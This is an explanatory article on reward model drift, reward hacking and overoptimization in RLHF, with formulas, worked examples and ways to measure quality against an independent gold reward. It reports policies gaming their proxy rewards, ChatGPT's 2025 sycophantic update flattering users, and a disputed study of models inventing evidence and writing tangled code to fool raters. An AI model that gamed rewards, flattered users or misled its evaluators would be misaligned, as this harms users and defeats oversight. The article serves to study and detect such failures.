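# Reward model drift and exploitation over long reinforcement learning from feedback runs

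## How training on a learned reward works, and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. It suits tasks where a good answer is easier to recognise than to define. For example, most people can say which of two summaries they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful one. A developer first trains a separate model, the reward model, to predict such preferences. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all trained with versions of this procedure.

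The reward model scores outputs in place of people because a training run needs far more scores than people could supply. It copies their judgement imperfectly, so its score is a proxy reward. Training raises this score, but it improves the quality of the outputs only to the extent that score and quality agree.

### From comparisons to a score

A labeller reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

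P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training the reward model means lowering this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so the reward model learns mostly from pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

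The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a raw reward of 3.2 means little by itself. Before comparing their reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each one so that the starting policy's average reward was zero.

The labels are noisy too. According to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*, raters in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study agreed with each other on roughly 73% of comparisons, and the reward model predicted the human choice about 70% of the time.

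### The training loop

In each step of the second stage, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The policy changes slightly with each batch, but the reward model stays the same.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, is the classic algorithm for the update. Alongside the policy, it trains a critic, a network that predicts how much reward to expect. If an answer earns more than predicted, it has a positive advantage, and the update makes its tokens more likely. If it earns less, the update makes them less likely. PPO also clips the update: once a token's probability has moved by more than, say, 20% from its value at the start of the batch, moving it further in that direction doesn't improve the training objective. Gao and colleagues point out that clipping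 limits change relative to a recent policy, not the starting one. It slows the policy's movement, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), common in recent work, does without a critic. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the last gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the last had scored 0.90. When only a trivial quirk of the reward model separates the answers in a group, that quirk can therefore carry as much weight as a real difference in quality.

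Many runs add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The objective becomes

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

and both averages run over the current policy's answers. The second term is the KL distance, in nats, and λ is the price of each nat. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero gives r − λ(1 + log(π/π₀)) + constant = 0, and rearranging gives

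π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

The best policy under the penalty is the old one with each answer's probability reweighted by exp(score/λ). A very large λ leaves the policy almost unchanged. As λ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer. Real training only approximates this solution, but it pushes the policy in the same direction. Without a penalty, the length of the run matters more. Gao and colleagues found that KL distance then grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

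Best-of-n sampling applies the same pressure without training, by having the policy write n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL distance has a closed form, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Researchers often use it to probe a reward model because it requires no training.

### AI judges with rubrics

Much current work replaces the trained reward model with an AI judge, a language model that a developer prompts to score answers. The judge's criteria are usually implicit, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes, unless they are written out in a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a recipe in which each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, the judge marks whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement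 Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also allows negative criteria, which an answer earns credit for avoiding.

For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose, and −2 for recommending a needless test. An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and skips the test scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. The rest of the training loop is the same as before, often with GRPO.

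The rubric makes the reward easier to read, but it is still a proxy, and errors can enter in two places. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer fails. In the data of Mahmoud and colleagues, a typical case is an answer that meets only one of a criterion's two requirements. The rubric may also omit something important, in which case even a faultless judge will reward a worse answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed had a meaningful effect on the trained policy.

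### Drift, exploitation and overoptimization

Three things can go wrong in such a run, and writers often blur them.

Reward model drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs as the policy's answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from. The name is slightly misleading because the reward model itself doesn't change, but its scores become less accurate measures of quality for the new answers. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores past the point where length helps.

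Drift by itself would produce errors in both directions, with some answers overrated and others underrated. Exploitation, also known as reward hacking, is what selection makes of those errors. Each update makes high-scoring answers more common, and an overrated answer is by definition one that scores too high. Underrated answers fade out. The policy therefore collects errors in its own favour, with no need for any intention to cheat. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this in a formula for AI judges:

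judge's score = gold reward + bias + noise

The gold reward represents real quality. In practice, it is the score from an independent measure not used in training. Exploitation occurs when the average bias of the policy's answers rises during training. The proxy–gold gap is the amount by which the proxy reward then overstates quality, with both on a comparable scale.

How much a policy can exploit a scorer depends on which way the scorer errs, because only wrongly given credit provides unearned reward. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the majority vote of three frontier models on science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly refused credit for 4.4%.

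Exploitation can happen without drift, because a scorer can misjudge familiar answers from the first training step. In a mild example that reached the public, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality with a reward meant to encourage playful language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in 76.2% of the datasets audited, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more after GPT-5.1 came out. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common there during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. Researchers now study why some traits spread like this, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more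 common.

Overoptimization is the stage of a run after the gold reward peaks, when further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern and fitted curves to it. Exploitation can start well before this stage, while real improvements still outweigh it. Overoptimization also differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an overoptimized policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer matches the goal.

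### Four ways a proxy fails

The general principle is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors, so the winners are worth less than they appear.
- Extremal: optimization reaches regions where the relationship between proxy and goal that held in ordinary cases no longer holds.
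- Causal: the optimizer changes something that merely correlates with the goal, and the goal does not follow.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own games the measure.

The first two kinds affect the gold reward differently. Suppose the proxy is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the noise has a third of the variance of quality. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings three quarters of a point of real quality at every level of optimization, so the gold reward never falls as the proxy reward rises. A peak followed by a fall needs another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute the falls in their experiments mainly to the extremal kind, which is another name for drift. They thought their 2022 models were too weak for the adversarial kind, and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of it.

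### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The starting policy gives A and B with probability 0.49 each, and C with probability 0.02. Their true worth is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy score is 0.6 times true worth, plus 0.4 for a spurious feature that only C has, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. This adapts a published example by Gans in which A and B also have a little of the spurious feature, and C's proxy score is only 0.02 higher than A's. Removing the feature from A and B widens that gap to 0.10, so the damage appears at less extreme values of λ.

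The scorer looks sound on the starting policy's answers. It correctly ranks 92% of randomly drawn pairs of different answers, because nearly all of those pairs consist of A and B.

We then multiply each initial probability by exp(score/λ). At λ = 0.1, A's weight is 0.49 × e^5.4 = 108.5, B's is 0.49 × e^3.6 = 17.9, and C's is 0.02 × e^6.4 = 12.0. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of 78%, 13% and 9%. The same calculation applies to lower values of λ.

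| λ | Share of A, B, C | Mean proxy score | Mean true worth | Pairs ranked correctly | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (no training) | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 92% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 78%, 13%, 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 56% | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 75%, 2%, 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 8% | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 14%, 0%, 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0% | 3.05 |

At λ = 0.1 the policy has improved, mostly by giving A where it used to give B, and the scorer ranks that pair correctly. But the policy also gives C more than four times as often as before, and C's spurious bonus accounts for 37% of the rise in the mean proxy score. Exploitation has therefore begun while true worth is still rising. Drift has begun too, since the scorer's accuracy has fallen from 92% to 56% even though none of its scores have changed. Overoptimization begins only after true worth peaks, near λ = 0.09. By λ = 0.02 the policy gives the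 worst answer 86% of the time and is far worse than it was before training.

The example makes the problem easy to detect, because C starts with a 2% share and would turn up in any modest sample. If C started at one in a million instead, it would still be negligible at λ = 0.02 but would make up more than 99% of answers at λ = 0.005. A run can therefore look clean for a long time because the flawed answers are rare at first, and then change quickly.

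Someone watching a real run can see only the proxy column and usually the KL column. The proxy score rises in every row, so it doesn't show where true quality peaks. Experiments therefore need to establish whether exploitation keeps growing as training continues, and how to detect that it has begun without knowing the true quality of every answer.

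## Choosing an independent measure of quality

Exploitation raises the score that training tracks, so detecting it requires a separate measure of quality, called a gold reward. In practice the gold reward comes from another imperfect scorer, and the most important requirement is that its errors differ from the proxy's. The second scorer can be trained on different data, come from a different developer, follow different instructions or grade different prompts, though more independence usually costs more.

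### A second reward model

The easiest check reuses comparisons that the developer already has. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) split their data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second, much as a held-out test set is used to detect whether a classifier has memorised its training examples. The experiment covered seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

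In every case the two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave the lower score. The difference is reward that the policy had earned from peculiarities of one half of the data. Small reward models were the least robust, and policies trained against them eventually scored poorly when the 52-billion-parameter model judged them.

Splitting the data lowers the reward model's accuracy, but perhaps not by much. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) found that doubling the number of comparisons raised its reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 points.

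The bigger weakness is that both halves come from the same people. The crowdworkers in the Anthropic study often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, and a reward model trained on either half can learn that preference. The study's reward models also scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". Bai and colleagues call their split test inconclusive for this reason. A widening gap between the two models is good evidence of exploitation, but the lack of a gap is only weak evidence against it.

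A related design uses a reward model as the source of the labels. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller proxies on its choices. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does the same, and repeats part of the work with feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The gold reward is exact by construction, and researchers can score as many answers as they like. The design is useful for studying training methods, but it leaves out every mistake that real labellers make and cannot be used to audit a run that learned from real people.

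### Stronger AI judges and panels

For a real run, the usual choice today is a more capable AI judge. *Rubric Dropout* describes runs that used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a different developer, as the gold judge. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, so it is too expensive for grading every training answer but affordable for periodic checks. If one grade takes 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, it costs 2.4 cents at the paper's listed prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens. Grading 1,000 answers every 20 steps over a 600-step run then costs $720.

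The evaluation prompts in those runs were also new to the policy, and their rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. Using different criteria matters because a policy can learn tricks that score well on one set of criteria, and a stronger judge applying the same set may still reward some of those tricks.

A panel of judges guards against the quirks of any single one. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They counted credit given by the training judge as wrong only when all three rejected it, so their estimates of exploitation are conservative.

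They also compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each field, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. Individual judges on the panel scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, so combining the judges brought them no closer to the experts than the best single judge. In a separate test, each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. The two results use different scales and different data, but together they suggest that the judges make many of the same errors, which voting cannot remove.

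This check is also limited because the experts labelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, two older OpenAI models, rather than from a policy late in training. Reward model drift is worst late in training, when answers are also most likely to be unfamiliar to a gold judge.

### What a biased judge can still show

A judge can be wrong about the level of quality and still be right about its direction. Let Q(t) be true quality at training step t, and suppose the gold judge always adds a fixed bias b:

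G(t) = Q(t) + b, so G(t₂) − G(t₁) = Q(t₂) − Q(t₁)

A harsh or generous judge shifts the whole curve down or up, so the bias cancels when points on the curve are compared, and it cannot make the curve fall while quality rises. *Rubric Dropout* relies on this argument. It treats the size of the gap between proxy and gold scores as uninterpretable and takes as its evidence that the gold score falls while the proxy score rises.

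A constant is a little too simple for rubric scores, which cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Fixed error rates are more realistic. If a judge credits a share f of the criteria that an answer fails, and rejects a share m of those it meets, then

G = (1 − m)Q + f(1 − Q) = f + (1 − f − m)Q

As long as f and m add up to less than 1, the score still rises and falls with quality, but by less. With f = 0.20 and m = 0.05, a 10-point fall in quality lowers the score by 7.5 points.

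The same formula holds for the proxy judge, so the scores from two judges with fixed error rates always move in the same direction, but the gap between them can still change. Suppose the proxy judge credits half of all failed criteria, the gold judge credits 5% of them, and neither rejects a criterion that the answer meets. If quality rises from 30% to 60%, the proxy score rises from 65% to 80% and the gold score from 33.5% to 62%. The gap shrinks from 31.5 points to 18, although neither judge's error rates have changed. Scores that move in opposite directions are therefore much stronger evidence of a change in error rates than a gap that changes size.

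The argument fails if the gold judge's errors change along with the policy. In one of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length. A gold judge that marks down long answers would show a decline in such a run even if the content stayed equally good, and one that favours long answers could hide a real decline. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges this limit and cites the answers themselves as supporting evidence, since late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

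The gap between the proxy and gold scores can't reveal an error that both judges share. Suppose the proxy score is Q + s + p and the gold score is Q + s + g, where Q is true quality, s is the shared error, and p and g are each judge's own errors. The difference between the scores is p − g, which doesn't include s. A policy that exploits s raises both scores together, so the run looks healthy. A slightly less accurate judge whose errors differ from the proxy's can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that shares them.

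### Outside benchmarks and fresh human ratings

An outside benchmark uses prompts and a standard that someone else has chosen. HealthBench, for example, pairs medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical policies on 1,000 of its prompts. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450 while its proxy reward stayed high. A policy trained with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed near that level.

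This result supports the panel's findings without using the training rubrics. However, it still relies on an AI judge, GPT-4.1, which comes from the same developer as GPT-4o-mini. A benchmark also covers only the faults its makers thought to test for.

Fresh human ratings are the most direct measure. People compare answers from several saved checkpoints with those of a fixed reference, such as the starting policy. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the rate at which they prefer each checkpoint to the same scale as the reward. If a late checkpoint scores 2 points above the starting policy, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it about 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 70% of the time, the real lead is log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 points, and the other 1.15 points are the proxy–gold gap. When Bai and colleagues made this kind of comparison, their policies improved, but by less than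 the reward model predicted.

The classic curve of human-judged quality against optimization comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. They varied the strength of the KL penalty to produce policies at different distances from the initial policy, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labellers preferred the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

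Once a policy is heavily over-optimized, the problem is obvious without a careful measure. Given a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, one such policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". That policy was about 250 nats from its starting point, whereas the study's final policies were 14 to 18 nats away. Human ratings are worth paying for between those distances, where answers still read well.

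Human raters are noisy and can change over time. Labellers in the summarisation study agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, at three times the cost. To catch changes in the labellers' standards, the researchers included comparisons between a fixed model's summaries and the human-written ones in most batches. A shift in the results would have meant that the raters had changed, but the researchers found little shift. The same control suits an AI judge accessed through a commercial API, where the provider may update the model partway through a run. Regrading the starting policy's saved answers at each check would reveal such an update.

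### Cases where the measure itself misled

The instructions given to a gold judge can reverse its verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues used their three-model panel to compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the model it started from. When given the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 over training, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and under 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. The policy learned to include more, and its answers nearly tripled in length.

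The judges without the rubric were not necessarily right. Their prompt told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, so in effect they were applying a different, shorter rubric. The disagreement was also much smaller on HealthBench, where the judges' overall rating without the rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against experts on single criteria, not on which whole answer was better, so the study doesn't show which verdict a doctor would share. But a team that measured quality only with the training rubric would have seen no problem, however strong its judges were.

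People can be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and gave an argument for its choice. They tried two reward models for this task, one trained on ratings of such arguments and one on general chat preferences. In the second, the model wrote short programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. Paid raters then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

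| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, raters' accuracy fell below chance. Raters checking programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the models were trained than before, so the problem was not a lack of effort. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests a rater would think to try.

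This result is now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the experiment in one of the three settings and found no support for the original claims, which weakens the case that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Their criticism concerns how the models were trained rather than the raters' scores, so the study remains useful as a warning that hurried raters can approve of answers that have become no more correct.

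In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating rose to over 80% after RLHF, a 48% increase over the baseline. The answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

The best-known failure of this kind in a product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

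The user trial was not fully independent of training, because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's user trials count these ratings among their main metrics. If users reward agreement, both the training signal and the trial will favour a more agreeable model. This bias is the shared error s in the formula above. The testers' unease was the only evidence from outside this feedback loop. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says it will block launches over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good.

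### How many prompts, and how often

Whatever the measure, a small fall in the gold reward may be noise. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint ensures that a harder batch of prompts isn't mistaken for a decline. The change for each prompt is its later score minus its earlier one. If these changes have standard deviation s across n prompts, the size of their average must exceed about 1.96 × s/√n to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level.

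If s is 22 points, a plausible figure for rubric scores, the threshold is 2.5 points with 300 prompts and 1.4 points with 1,000. Using fresh prompts each time would raise the 300-prompt threshold to about 4 points if scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 25. Anyone running such a check can replace 22 with the value of s from their own first two checkpoints.

A change that sits right at the threshold will be missed half the time. For an 80% chance of catching a real change of size d, n has to be about (2.8 × s/d)²:

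| Real change in gold reward | Prompts needed (s = 22 points) |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 150 |
| 3 points | 420 |
| 2 points | 950 |
| 1 point | 3,800 |

Published runs fall in the middle of this range. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel grade 300 prompts every 25 steps. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score fell from 37.9% at step 350 to 36.0% at step 450, which could be noise under these assumptions. The HealthBench score in the same run fell by 1.5 points on 1,000 prompts, which is just above the threshold. The last four checkpoints all scored lower than the two around the peak, which makes this decline more convincing.

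Picking the checkpoint with the highest score introduces bias. The highest of ten noisy scores is probably a lucky one, so the next score will tend to be lower even if quality hasn't changed. A long run also gives more chances to mistake noise for a decline. It is safer to wait for two low scores in a row, or to compare averages over several neighbouring checkpoints.

Human ratings need larger samples, because each comparison yields only a win or a loss. Having the same 80% chance of detecting a fall in win rate from 65% to 60% takes about 1,500 comparisons at each checkpoint. These would cost $2,200 to $4,400 at the $1.50 to $3 per judgement that Wen and colleagues paid for their question task. The AI judge priced earlier costs about $24 for 1,000 grades.

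A sensible plan for a run of several hundred steps is to have an AI judge from another developer grade answers to about 300 fixed prompts every 20 to 25 steps, with and without the rubric. If the score seems to have peaked, the same judge can grade answers to 1,000 prompts from the checkpoints on either side of the peak. People then need to compare only three policies: the starting one, the one at the AI judge's peak, and the latest. Saving every checkpoint's answers takes very little storage and lets people regrade the whole run if a better judge appears or someone notices a fault that nobody had thought to measure.

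These thresholds apply within a single run. Comparing two runs adds noise, because training itself is partly random. *Rubric Dropout* includes two pairs of runs with identical settings. Their average gold scores late in training were 25.1% and 25.9% in one pair, and 23.1% and 26.2% in the other. If two training methods are compared using one run each, a difference of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance, however many prompts the judge graded.

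## Estimating how far a reward model can be optimized

Grading checkpoints against a gold reward reveals a peak only after training has passed it. Before a run starts, developers would like to know roughly how far the policy can move before further training makes it worse. In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to forecast this, and many later studies reuse their set-up or formulas.

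### The original experiment

The experiment replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers kept 10,000 pairs for testing and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n sampling and PPO without a KL penalty, and scored its answers with the gold model. They expressed these scores in standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

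With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas describe the curves, where d is the square root of the KL distance:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning (RL): R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means the gold reward climbs faster at first, and a larger β means the gains shrink sooner. Both values come from fitting the formula to measurements, and they differ between the two methods.

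The square root in d makes sense for best-of-n because the best of n draws from a normal distribution beats the average by roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations, and the KL distance is close to log n when n is large. With a perfect scorer, quality would therefore grow roughly in proportion to d. An imperfect scorer lowers α and adds the β term.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The RL formula is flawed near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

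### Where the gold reward peaks

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β)

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, and its height is 1. The formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n then gives n = 147. Drawing more than 147 samples and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward would make the answers worse on average. (Strictly, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes, this formula gives an upper bound on the KL distance.)

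For RL, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with height βd

If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, or about 20 nats, and its height is 1.79. These coefficients are illustrative, and the table continues both examples.

| KL distance (nats) | Gold reward with RL | Gold reward with best-of-n | Samples needed for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 6 |
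| 4 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 147 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 0.66 | 60,000 |
| 20 | 1.79 | out of reach | over a billion |
| 50 | 1.54 | out of reach | |
| 100 | 0.79 | out of reach | |
| 148 | 0.00 | out of reach | |

The RL curve also has a fixed shape. If u is the distance d divided by its value at the peak, then

gold reward / peak gold reward = u(1 − log u)

whatever α and β are. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so u is simply the fraction of the way to the peak. A run that stops halfway keeps 85% of the possible gain. One that continues for 50% too long keeps 89%, and one that continues for twice as long as it should keeps 61%. At 2.7 times the ideal length, the whole gain is gone. For a run that peaks at step 300, that would be around step 815.

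Missing the peak by a moderate amount therefore loses little gold reward. The danger is training for several times the right length, which can easily happen when nobody is measuring a gold reward and the proxy reward is still rising.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models tolerated more optimization. In the RL experiments, a single value of α fitted every reward model, while β fell roughly logarithmically with reward model size. Early training was about equally productive with small and large reward models, but the large ones stayed useful for longer. Small changes in β have large effects because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering it from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises its height from 1.79 to 2.24.

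More data helped too, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and larger models needed almost as much data to cross that threshold. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. Compared with a loss of 0.693 for guessing, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

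Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the height of the peak does follow a rule, growing in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and looked for the value of n with the highest gold reward.

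The fit was close (R² of 0.95 to 0.99) across ten combinations of model size, label noise and optimization method. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two of the ten, so the exact form is uncertain. Under either form, each tenfold increase in comparisons adds at most about as much as the previous one did.

The study also derives a limit on the possible gain, assuming that the gold rewards of answers are normally distributed:

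gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of gold rewards, K is the KL distance the policy may use, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support further gains, so the KL budget should grow with log M. Ten times as much data justifies at most 2.3 more nats of KL. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers without training any policies, so these KL values don't carry over to a PPO run.

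KL distance can't be compared directly between RL and best-of-n, because RL moves much further from the initial policy for the same improvement. A policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, and these changes still increase the KL distance. The two methods look more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward, although RL starts with a larger proxy–gold gap and peaks at a higher gold reward. A KL limit found with best-of-n therefore can't be used to decide when to stop an RL run.

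Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance and had almost the same proxy–gold gap. Only two sizes were tested, a limitation that *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) also notes, and later results are mixed.

The KL penalty acted like early stopping. Runs with different penalties reached the same gold reward at the same KL distance, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle sooner. At any given distance, the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward by raising only the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

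The formula also predicts the benefit of retraining the reward model. Suppose a developer divides the total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. A single round peaks at a height of βd, so covering the same distance in two rounds adds log 2 times that height, or 69%, and four rounds add 139%.

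This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must also fail for large k, because the formula's slope is infinite at the start, which would make the gains from ever shorter rounds unlimited. The logarithm implies that each extra round helps less than the last, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

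### Training without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It relies on the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/λ). Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers, so the policy's own probabilities can replace a score. One might expect this to prevent overoptimization, because there is no separate scorer to exploit.

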